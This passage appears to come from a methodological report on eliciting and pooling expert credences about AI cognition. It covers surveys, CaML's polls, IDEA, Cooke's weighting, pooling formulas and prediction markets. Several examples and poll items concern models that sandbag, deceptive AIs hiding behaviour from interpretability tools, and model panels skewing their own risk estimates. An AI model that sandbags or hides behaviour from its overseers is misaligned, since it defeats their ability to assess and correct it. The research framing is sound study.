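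Højer and colleagues partly separated disagreement about what "intelligence" means from disagreement about current systems. They asked which criteria matter for intelligence and, separately, which of those criteria current systems lack. More than 80% of respondents considered generalisation, adaptability and reasoning each relevant, and between 54% and 59% said that current systems lacked each of them. So respondents largely agreed on the criteria but were more divided about whether current systems meet them, although "reasoning" may mean different things to different people.

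The two surveys are poor evidence that opinion about understanding has changed since 2022, although Højer and colleagues see a change. Respondents were evenly split in 2022, while only about a third of those who completed the later checklist marked understanding as something current systems lack. But respondents who left a box unticked did not necessarily think that current systems have the ability. Embodiment was on the same list, and 47% did not mark it as lacking, although a chatbot has no body. The 2022 question was also about what some model could do in principle, while the checklist was about current systems.

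The form of the question can exclude some answers. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by a given date. The median was 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. They asked others for the year by which the probability would reach a given level, and the median year for 50% was 2050. The two versions produced similar forecasts overall. But respondents who had to name a year could not answer "never", even though the researchers on average gave a 29% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience.

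Organisers can also ask narrower questions in place of the broad one. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), experts judged whether the language models of 2024 showed particular indicators of consciousness. A statistical model then converted their average ratings into a probability of consciousness under each of several views of what consciousness is. This resembles asking for a credence under each definition of "introspective". But only six experts rated every indicator, and ten more rated some. Averaging also hides where the experts disagreed.

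### Why a share of people agreeing is not a probability

Suppose 100 researchers consider whether a model sandbagged. Of these, 84 have a credence of 55% and 16 have a credence of 5%. If the organisers ask them to agree or disagree, 84% will agree. But their average credence is

0.84 × 55% + 0.16 × 5% = 47%

so on average they think it slightly more likely that the model did not sandbag. If the 84 had credences of 95% instead, the survey would report the same 84%.

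If people agree exactly when their credence is above 50%, and a share s of them agree, the average credence can be anywhere between s/2 and (1 + s)/2. That range is always 50 points wide. It runs from about 26% to 76% for the 51% in the NLP survey, and from about 15% to 65% for the 29% who called current systems intelligent. Adding the options "weakly agree" and "weakly disagree" gives more information only if the reader knows what credence each respondent meant by "weakly".

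Shares of respondents and median credences often appear next to each other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites two surveys as evidence that experts doubt current AI systems are conscious. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that current systems are conscious and 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. Dreksler and colleagues' survey found a median credence of 1%. Both results suggest doubt, but the 3.39% is a share of people and the 1% is a probability, and the philosophers answered two years before the release of ChatGPT.

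Survey organisers have to choose how to summarise the credences they collect. The 1% figure from Dreksler and colleagues is a median, so at least half of the researchers gave 1% or less. The mean was 12.5%, because a minority gave much higher answers. Either number could appear in a headline as "what AI researchers think", so publishing the whole distribution is better. It may also never be possible to score these credences. The same researchers gave a median credence of only 60% that people would be able to tell if an AI system did have subjective experience.

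### The CaML polls

CaML's polls addressed current disputes about model cognition more directly. The statements included "Current AIs are capable of suffering" and a claim that most current evidence of misalignment is really models playing the role of a misaligned AI. Fourteen researchers first answered 14 polls privately. CaML then posted those polls and one more on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, where they received 1,444 votes, an average of 96 per poll.

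One statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a model is computing internally. Of the community's votes, 84% were on the agree side. CaML describes the panel as more evenly split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5.

The 84% is a share of the community's votes, while the panel's figure is an average position. If every community member had voted one step from neutral, 84% agreement would have meant an average of 0.84 − 0.16 = +0.68, not far from the panel's. CaML's chart of individual votes does show the panel as more divided, so there is probably a real difference, but the 84% doesn't show how large it is. The panel's average is also imprecise. With 14 people and a standard deviation of 2.6, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points either way even if the panel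 were a random sample. CaML also added clarifications to the polls after hearing from the panel, so the two groups may not have answered quite the same question.

Another problem is that CaML told the community "% agree is your % credence in a given position", but the scale runs from 100% disagree, through neutral, to 100% agree. Someone with a credence of 30% who follows the instruction literally will vote "30% agree", which counts as agreement. If neutral stands for a credence of 50%, that person should vote "40% disagree", and a vote of "30% agree" expresses a credence of 65%.

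CaML seems to have intended the version of the scale with 50% in the middle. In the discussion of an earlier round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), Miles Tidmarsh of CaML said that 100% agree would mean "definitely true" and 30% disagree would mean "probably not". If the panel used the scale this way, its +0.4 corresponds to an average credence of 54%.

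Some voters used the scale to express something other than probability. In the earlier round, Dawn Drescher gave the maximum vote to a statement about competition between powerful AIs destroying most of the future's value. She thought the suffering she feared was less likely than the word "will" implied, but it would be so much worse than the loss described that she felt even the maximum understated her view. Tidmarsh replied that the organisers had found no good simple way to handle such risks.

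CaML also acknowledges that it could not tell neutrality from uncertainty. A middle vote might come from someone who has studied the evidence and ended up near 50%, or from someone who has no idea. Others with no idea may have skipped the question. Michael and colleagues handled this better in 2022 by letting people say that they knew too little or that the question was ill-posed.

The most detailed objection was about undefined terms. In the comments on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), Vasco Grilo wrote that his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. He recommended making each question clear enough for the forecasting site Metaculus, and said he would otherwise put very little weight on the results. Another voter reported changing an answer "quite a lot" after learning from a comment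 that the organisers meant something else.

Jonah Woodward of CaML said he would consider how specific future questions should be, but that clarifying them might make the polls less accessible. Tidmarsh defended the vagueness of "AI consciousness" in one poll as deliberate. The poll compared research on AI suffering with research on AI consciousness, and he thought a narrower definition would have made people also weigh priorities within the field.

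Woodward's trade-off is real, since fewer people would answer a poll with a page of definitions. But Grilo's objection seems right for the interpretability statement. CaML defined deceptive AIs as those trying to hide features of themselves from humans and operators, but did not say which models or tools it meant, or how often the hiding had to succeed. One panellist thought it would happen only under strong training pressure or if the AI had a lot of control over training. Another expected a cat-and-mouse contest. Two people could agree on how such a contest would go and still vote differently, if one counts a single successful evasion as enough and the other requires evasion to be the normal result.

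Howie Lempel objected to the choice of panel. By his count, about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually focused on suffering. He thought nobody would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on such topics, and that CaML should have mentioned this caveat before the end of its report. CaML agreed that the criticism was fair and said it could move the caveat to the top, but argued that it helps to have people who have thought deeply about the area. That is a reasonable defence for questions about suffering, but a panel selected for its interest in suffering may have little of the interpretability expertise needed to judge whether a model can hide from interpretability tools.

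### Asking people to predict the answers

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many people in the field would agree with each statement, which can expose researchers' false beliefs about each other. The largest error was about scaling. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree that existing techniques, with enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. Researchers who argue against that view may be putting effort into rebutting a position that few of their colleagues hold.

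Respondents predicted, on average, 49% agreement that language models could understand language, which was almost exactly right. Michael and colleagues conclude that the field knows this question is controversial, but that may give respondents too much credit. Respondents also predicted 47% agreement that text-only tests can measure understanding (the result was 36%) and 51% agreement with rules protecting authors' anonymity (the result was 63%). People who don't know what their colleagues think may guess near 50%, and their average will look accurate whenever the field is evenly divided.

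The same pattern appears in Caviola and Saad's survey, where participants predicted their own expert group's median probability for digital minds by 2040. The groups' average predictions all fell between 30% and 42%, while the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%. The philosophers and other academics were off by less than two points, but their median happened to fall within the range that all the groups predicted. AI research and policy experts guessed 18 points too low. Caviola and Saad suggest that social pressure may keep people from voicing high credences, or that participants did not account for the kind of person who takes such a survey. Participants' pay depended partly on the accuracy of these predictions, which is one way to reward answers when nobody can check the truth.

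Researchers can easily mistake a prediction about other people's answers for a credence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After criticism, it corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

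The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two numbers differ. To adapt titotal's example, suppose an expert has a credence of 23% in rapid progress. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. Her best prediction of the share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

If the report treated that answer as her credence, the figure would be 13 points too high. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question.

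The institute argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. But a countable answer is not much use to readers who want to know something else. titotal proposes asking for the credence directly as well as asking a question that can be scored. A survey on introspection could likewise ask researchers for their credence that a model is introspective, on a stated definition, and then what share of their colleagues they expect to say so in two years.

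### Asking the same people again

LEAP asks its panel new questions every month and sometimes repeats an old one. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, its members forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale that compares technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Surveying different people each time could have revealed the small rise in the averages, but not how individuals changed their forecasts.

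Surveying the same people each time also prevents a change in who responds from looking like a change in opinion. Højer and colleagues found that 56% of students and 23% of senior researchers agreed that current systems are intelligent. At those rates, if the share of students in a survey of these two groups rose from 30% to 60%, agreement would rise from 33% to 43% without anybody changing their mind.

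Panels have weaknesses too. LEAP recruited more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, but at least a quarter of them are missing from the comparison, and their views may have changed differently from those of the people included. Panelists who remember their earlier answers may also want to appear consistent.

For claims about model cognition, organisers could schedule survey rounds before and after experiments. Before a team tested a new model for introspection, panel members would say what their credence in a broad claim would be given particular results. They would give their credence again once the result was out. Comparing the two rounds would show who had updated as they said they would, even if nobody ever settled the broad claim.

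## Structured group elicitation and the pooling of judgments

Survey respondents do not find out what the others think or why, so nobody corrects a respondent who misreads a question or has never heard of an important control experiment. Structured elicitation lets a smaller group of experts learn from one another's evidence without copying whoever is most senior or sounds most certain.

### Delphi and IDEA

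The Delphi method goes back to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits with the core principles of structured elicitation: repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert first answers privately. The organisers then send everyone a summary, and the experts answer again. After one or more such rounds, the organisers combine the final answers with a formula. The standard version has no open discussion, so an expert with an unusual answer may get little chance to defend it.

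The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps for conservation scientists and recommend groups of about 10 to 20 people. A group could use the protocol to estimate the probability that Qwen3-235B will pass the three-answer test, which requires it to tell injected concepts from suggestive prompts.

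1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question without talking to the others and gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best guess. The order matters, because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it. The organisers hold back their own background material until this round is over, for the same reason.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see a chart of everyone's numbers under codenames. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true answer high or low. The group clears up the wording and shares evidence, but does not try to agree.
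3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a new set of numbers.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers average the second-round answers.

Other procedures aim for agreement. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes one, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which experts discuss their individual judgments until they reach a consensus. IDEA seems better for claims about model cognition, because a forced consensus would hide the disagreement that a record of credences should show.

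In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After a discussion, only three experts changed their answers, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Taking the median in the first round would also have removed most of the error. But an outlier has little effect on a median even when that person knows something the others don't, and a discussion can bring that knowledge out.

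In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the procedure on questions about natural resources. Pooled judgments almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved the answers and removed ambiguity. Removing ambiguity would have helped CaML's voters, some of whom complained about undefined terms. Researchers have also used IDEA to judge whether published findings will replicate, as *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* describes.

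Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare for the procedure and another two to six weeks for the elicitation. Even with this procedure, experts who decline may hold different views from those who take part. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, advise organisers to record why experts decline, so that they can check whether the reasons are related to the experts' views.

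### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

IDEA normally gives every expert the same weight. Some experts are better than others, but Hemming and colleagues warn that age, experience and publications are poor guides to which ones. The best guide is how well an expert has done on closely related questions. Roger Cooke's classical model measures this during the elicitation.

The experts answer the questions of interest and a set of test questions, often about ten, from their own field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. The answer to every question is a quantity. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. These values create four bands, and if she is well calibrated, the truth will land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

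Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. Let N be the number of test questions, s the share of true values that landed in a band, and p the share that should have. Then

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where the sum runs over the four bands. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would exceed T. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so higher is better.

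An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones:

information = Σ p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the fraction of the plausible range that a band covers, and the organisers average the result over the test questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff.

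Suppose three experts, Fay, Gil and Hal, answer ten test questions. Fay's information score is 0.23, which is what she would get for answering 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Gil and Hal give ranges a third as wide and each score 1.15, as they would for answering 40, 50 and 60.

| Expert | True values in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 57% |
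| Gil | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 43% |
| Hal | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | under 1% |

The truth fell outside Gil's 90% ranges four times out of ten, but his ranges were so narrow that he still gets a lot of weight. Hal missed two more times than Gil, but his calibration score is more than 50 times lower. Nane and Cooke (2024) point out in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that calibration scores also vary much more than information scores in real panels, so calibration largely determines the weights. Organisers usually choose the cutoff that gives the pooled answer its best score on the test questions. Calleo notes that this typically leaves one or two experts with almost all the weight.

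The pooled answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, explain why averaging the ends of the experts' ranges instead is a mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, an equally narrow range that both experts consider unlikely. IDEA normally averages the ends because this is simple, though Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that large later comparisons found it performs poorly.

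### Do the weights help?

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 early studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison measured success with the classical model's own formula, on the same test questions that had set the weights.

A fairer comparison sets the weights on some of the test questions and scores the pooled answers on the rest. Early attempts gave mixed results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that Clemen found performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Those researchers left out one question at a time, which Cooke considers biased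 against performance weights. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the questions, and performance weights did better in 26 of 33 newer studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that strong would be about two in ten million.

This answers the objection about reusing questions, but success was still measured by calibration × information. Equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43, and performance weights scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so the loss is modest. But someone writing a safety case might reasonably refuse to give up any calibration for narrower ranges.

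Some evidence doesn't depend on the formula. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, who tried every way of splitting the test questions in the older studies. The truth was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions, though that number is less impressive than it looks because the predictions reuse the same few dozen studies. Calleo ran simulations and scored them with a proper scoring rule. Performance weights clearly beat equal weights when they had no optimised cutoff, but the usual version, which has one, gained little or nothing.

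Bolger and Rowe object that ten test questions are too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites their estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Cooke and colleagues later tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by randomly reassigning answers among the members of each panel. Members differed much more in the real panels than in the scrambled ones, so some experts really are better. Bolger and Rowe could still be right that ten questions give only a rough idea of how good any one expert is.

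### Turning many credences into one

For a yes-or-no claim, each expert gives a single credence. There are three common ways to pool them. The arithmetic mean adds the credences and divides by the number of experts. The median is the middle credence. The geometric mean of odds first converts each credence p into odds, p / (1 − p), so that 90% becomes 9 and 10% becomes 1/9. It then multiplies the odds of all n experts, takes the nth root, and converts the result back:

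pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled credence = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The conversion to odds is necessary because taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would give inconsistent results. Colson and Cooke note that the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.10. If two experts give a claim those probabilities, they give its negation 0.99 and 0.01, so the negation also gets about 0.10, even though the two pooled probabilities have to add up to 1. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for both.

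| Credences (%) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 50, 90, 95 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 20, 20, 30, 40 | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.01, 20, 20, 30, 40 | 22% | 20% | 7% |

In the last two rows, one expert's credence goes from 1% to 0.01%. The mean and the median barely change, but the geometric mean of odds falls by half. A single credence of 0% would make it zero, whatever the other experts said. This sensitivity is appropriate if extreme credences reflect strong evidence. On claims about model cognition, they may be more likely to reflect overconfidence or a strict definition, which is a reason to prefer the median or the mean.

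The first two rows have the same pooled values. In the second row, the odds are 1/19, 1/9, 1, 9 and 19, which multiply to 1, so their geometric mean is also 1, a probability of 50%. The median and the geometric mean of odds can therefore hide a split between camps, as an average does. Organisers should publish the distribution along with the pooled number. Hemming and colleagues recommend reporting every expert's second-round estimate.

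Forecasters sometimes push a pooled credence towards 0% or 100%, which they call extremising. Suppose three researchers start at 50% on whether a model sandbagged. Each then runs a different experiment and ends up at 70%, or odds of 7/3. Averaging gives 70%. But if the three results are independent, someone who knew all of them would multiply the odds:

(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, which is a credence of about 93%

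A general way to adjust a pooled credence is to raise its odds to a power a. If three researchers have a pooled credence of 70%, it stays at 70% with a = 1 and becomes 93% with a = 3. If all three had based their judgments on the same experiment, 70% would be right and raising it would be a mistake. The best power therefore depends on how much of their evidence they share. Organisers normally estimate this power from settled questions, but there are hardly any about model cognition.

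Pushing the pooled credence towards an extreme can even move it in the wrong direction. Suppose the three researchers had started at 90%, because most models like this one sandbag, and each had found independent evidence that lowered their credence to 70%. Someone who knew all three results would have a credence of only about 14%. Pushing 70% towards 100% assumes, in effect, that everyone started at 50%.

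### Experts who have read the same papers

Averaging improves accuracy because individual errors partly cancel out. Errors that everyone shares do not. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two.

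Nane and Cooke's data show how strongly experts' errors can be shared. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. On one question, the true value was at or above the 95th percentile given by 18 of the 20 experts, though a calibrated expert would have only a 5% chance of this. Nane and Cooke measured where the true value fell within each expert's distribution for each question. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained about 2%. If the experts had erred independently, differences between questions would have explained only around 5%. People with the same evidence will often be surprised by the same facts, so these shared errors don't show that the experts were careless.

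Researchers on introspection probably share much of their evidence. Most of it comes from a handful of papers, several of which use concept injection, and Lindsey is an author of two. If the method has an undiscovered flaw, fifty people who have read those papers will mostly be wrong in the same direction. Organisers can ask each expert which results influenced them most and whether they have seen any unpublished results. They should also recruit people who work with different methods, even if those people know less about concept injection.

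Discussion makes the experts' evidence overlap more, but it is still worthwhile because each expert ends up better informed. If everyone's second-round judgment already takes everyone else's evidence into account, organisers should not extremise the pooled result, because that would count the evidence twice.

### Elicitation in AI risk modelling

AI risk researchers already use these methods. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from around the world. Other projects ask experts for probabilities to use in quantitative models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Malcolm Murray and colleagues that breaks a threat, such as a cyberattack, into steps. Experts look at how an AI model performs on a benchmark and estimate how much a model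 of that ability would help an attacker at each step. The modellers fit a distribution to the answers and simulate the whole attack many times to estimate the yearly damage.

Jackson and colleagues' report, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the growing use of elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak evaluations. It warns that relying too much on elicitation shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment. The same risk applies to research on model cognition. When Singh and colleagues added the gaslight control, they learned something about language models that discussion among experts could not have revealed.

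The workshop participants also thought that very few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk well enough to give meaningful estimates. Superforecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody knows whether their skill extends to such technical questions. This shortage is one reason people are interested in replacing human experts with language models, which are cheap and always available. Some studies have found that the models' estimates correlate strongly with those of human experts, but estimates can do so and still all be far too high.

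Jackson and colleagues have several doubts about replacing human judgments with AI models' estimates. The models' estimates reflect their training data and may be biased or open to manipulation. For catastrophic risks, there are hardly any known outcomes to check them against. Policymakers may also trust them less than human judgments, even when they are equally accurate. Using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems is also circular, particularly if more capable models detect what the estimates are for and adjust them. Jackson and colleagues do not reject the idea, but they call for rigorous validation and human oversight.

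The circularity is even worse for claims about model cognition. If the question is whether models like Claude sandbag, a panel of such models could sandbag in its answers, and models trained to deny having inner states may simply repeat the denial. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models and finds that the test questions identify unreliable members. However, such questions would not reveal a bias that all the models share and that appears only when they are asked about themselves.

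### Test questions about model cognition

To weight human experts' judgments about model cognition, organisers would need questions from the field whose answers the experts could not look up, and such questions are scarce. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that even forecasters of general AI progress lack settled forecasts against which to check their calibration.

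Unpublished experiments are the most practical source of questions. A team that has just run the three-answer test on a new model could keep the results private for a few weeks while experts estimate them. For example, experts could estimate the percentage of 400 gaslight trials in which the model answered "injection", which fits Cooke's format because it is a quantity. They could also estimate how far detection rises after researchers remove a model's refusal direction, or how accurately a linear probe locates an injection. Organisers could also use models in which researchers have planted a hidden behaviour.

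The test questions should not all depend on the same method or family of models. If ten questions were all about concept injection in one model family, a single surprise about the method might affect every answer, and even a perfectly calibrated expert would then score badly. Calleo examined three studies whose test questions repeated similar measurements across regions and periods, and the main estimates were that their 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also rescored 453 experts from 45 studies. By the usual calculation, 75% of them had calibration scores below 0.05, but this share fell to about 53% on the assumption that every study's questions carried only half as much information as they appeared to. Organisers should therefore mix methods, model families and research teams. They also have to keep the list short, because Hemming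 and colleagues recommend asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day, and ten test questions would take up at least half of that.

A larger difficulty is that skill on the test questions may not carry over to the claims of interest. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers rarely learn the true answers to the real questions, so nearly all the evidence for performance weights comes from using performance on one set of test questions to predict performance on another. A reactor engineer who estimates known failure rates well can probably estimate unknown ones well too. It is less clear that a researcher who predicts detection rates well has any insight into whether a model represents its own states, since she may just be good at guessing how experiments turn out.

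Until someone has evidence that skill on the test questions carries over to contested claims about model cognition, equal weights seem safer for the main result. The organisers could publish each expert's test scores and credence together under a codename, so that readers who trust the test questions can calculate a weighted version themselves.

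## Prediction markets on scientific claims

Surveys and expert panels depend on people answering carefully and honestly. A prediction market gives them a financial reason to do so. The proposal to use such markets in science goes back to the economist Robin Hanson's *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990).

### The problem Hanson wanted to solve

Hanson complained that academics advance by telling a good story. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today, and people who turn out years later to have been right get little reward. He wanted researchers to bet on their claims, and journalists and policymakers to treat the current betting odds as the field's consensus.

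One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Other scientists called it impossible, and Wegener died an outcast in 1930, decades before they took the theory seriously. In a betting market, he could have offered to stake one unit to win four, in effect giving his theory at least a 20% chance. His opponents would have had to accept that estimate or risk money to lower it, since ridicule alone would not have changed it.

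Hanson also saw the markets as a way to pay for research, since a laboratory could recover its costs by trading on its results before publishing them. In his hypothetical example, a foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino. A laboratory spends $300,000 on measuring it, quietly bets on its result, publishes, and sells its contracts for a profit of $400,000 once the price has moved.

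The idea took a long time to reach working scientists. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) quotes an account of how the economist Anna Dreber came to run markets on whether psychology findings would replicate. She was in a bar, wondering how good her instincts about a doubtful study were, when her roommate Thomas Pfeiffer brought up Hanson's paper. Prices in such markets have since predicted replications with some success.

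*Prediction Markets for Science* (Simply Statistics, 2015) objects that only an experiment provides real information about a hypothesis, and few traders will have run one. The rest contribute opinions. This is a good argument against replacing experiments with markets. But credences are opinions, so when the goal is to record them, it matters more whether the market price represents them fairly.

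### How a market maker sets the price

If a contract pays one unit when a claim is true, a price of 0.32 implies a probability of 32%. On an ordinary exchange, every buyer needs a seller, and on an obscure scientific question there may not be one. An automated market maker solves this problem with a program that always offers to trade, raising its price as people buy and lowering it as they sell.

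The most common version uses Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives its cost function for a yes-or-no claim. With a starting price of 50%, it is

C(q) = b × ln(e^(q/b) + 1)

Here q is the number of contracts the program has sold so far, minus those it has bought back. The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter, which controls how slowly the price moves. Someone who buys x contracts pays C(q + x) − C(q), and the current price is

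price = e^(q/b) / (e^(q/b) + 1)

Suppose b is 100, nobody has traded yet, and a researcher has a credence of 70% that a model sandbagged. The price reaches 70% when e^(q/100) = 0.7/0.3, so she has to buy

100 × ln(7/3) ≈ 85 contracts

and they cost her

100 × ln(7/3 + 1) − 100 × ln 2 = 100 × ln(5/3) ≈ 51 units

She gains about 34 units if the claim is true and loses 51 if it is false, so her expected gain is 8.2 by her own credence. It would be 6.1 if she stopped at a price of 60% and 5.4 if she went on to 80%. Her expected gain is highest when she moves the price exactly to her credence.

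This is because her profit is 100 times the improvement in the logarithmic score from the old price to the new one. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) explains that each trader in effect receives the score for the new probability and pays the previous trader's score. A market with one trader therefore works like an ordinary proper scoring rule.

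Payments for intermediate price moves cancel out, so the sponsor's gain or loss depends only on the first price, the last price and the outcome. If the price starts at 50% and ends at 90%, the sponsor loses 59 units if the claim is true and gains 161 if it is false. The loss approaches its maximum of 100 × ln 2, or about 69 units, as the final price approaches certainty on the correct side. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) shows that the maximum loss for a question with N possible answers is b × ln N, where b is 100 in this example.

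The sponsor can spend less by lowering b, but then small trades move the price a long way. With b at 10, the researcher could have moved the price to 70% for about 5 units. Other formulas do not avoid this trade-off. Chen (2012) proves in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that for a given maximum loss, no market maker can be more liquid than the others at every price.

Experimental evidence suggests that the automated market maker improves accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting tournament on world events that randomly assigned more than 1,300 people either to a market with an automated market maker or to one where they traded with each other. Over 147 questions, the automated version was more accurate, especially when few people traded. A small market can also do well if its traders are good. In the tournament's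 next season, 122 traders with excellent records were more accurate than 404 others using the same type of market.

### When a price is not a collective credence

A price of 50% on a new question may mean only that nobody has traded. With a handful of traders, the price depends heavily on who traded last. On the play-money site Manifold, the price of *Will a conscious computer be built before 2050?* was 47% with six traders in February 2025, 72% with nine in April and 60% with 12 in September. The organiser clarified the rules in May, but this made a "yes" easier, so it does not explain the fall. These swings are not good evidence that expert opinion changed.

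Even with many traders, the price gives more weight to people who bet more. Suppose that traders deal only with each other, and that each tries to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard model of cautious betting. At price m, someone with wealth W and credence p will buy

W × (p − m) / (m × (1 − m)) contracts

and will sell if this number is negative. Purchases and sales balance when m is the average credence weighted by wealth. If nine researchers with $100 each have a credence of 30% and one investor with $900 has a credence of 80%, the price will be 55%, although the average credence is 35%. Hanson answers that rich people who bet carelessly will lose their riches. That takes many settled bets, and there are few about model cognition.

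People may also bet for reasons other than belief. An employee whose savings are in an AI company's shares might insure against a scandal by buying contracts that pay out if the company's model sandbagged. Hanson expects such distortions to be minor unless traders' outside stakes are correlated with their beliefs and large relative to their wealth. Both conditions could hold at a leading AI developer.

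Long delays before payout make prices less informative. Consider a trader with a credence of 80% who could earn 5% a year elsewhere. If the contract pays out in one year, she will buy it below 76 cents and bet against it above 81 cents, so her trades keep the price close to her credence. If it pays out in 25 years and her stake earns nothing in the meantime, she will buy only below 24 cents and bet against it only above 94 cents. At any price in between, she will not trade, so her credence will not affect the price.

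Hanson's remedy is to invest the stakes in shares or other assets, so that they grow until the judge rules. He also points out that traders can sell early, just as people buy forty-year bonds without planning to hold them to maturity. But someone who plans to sell next year is betting on what other traders will think then. Also, people who bet that AI will wipe out humanity cannot enjoy their winnings if they are right. A commenter on *AI Doom Markets* therefore calls many such markets "mana-weighted polls", mana being Manifold's play money.

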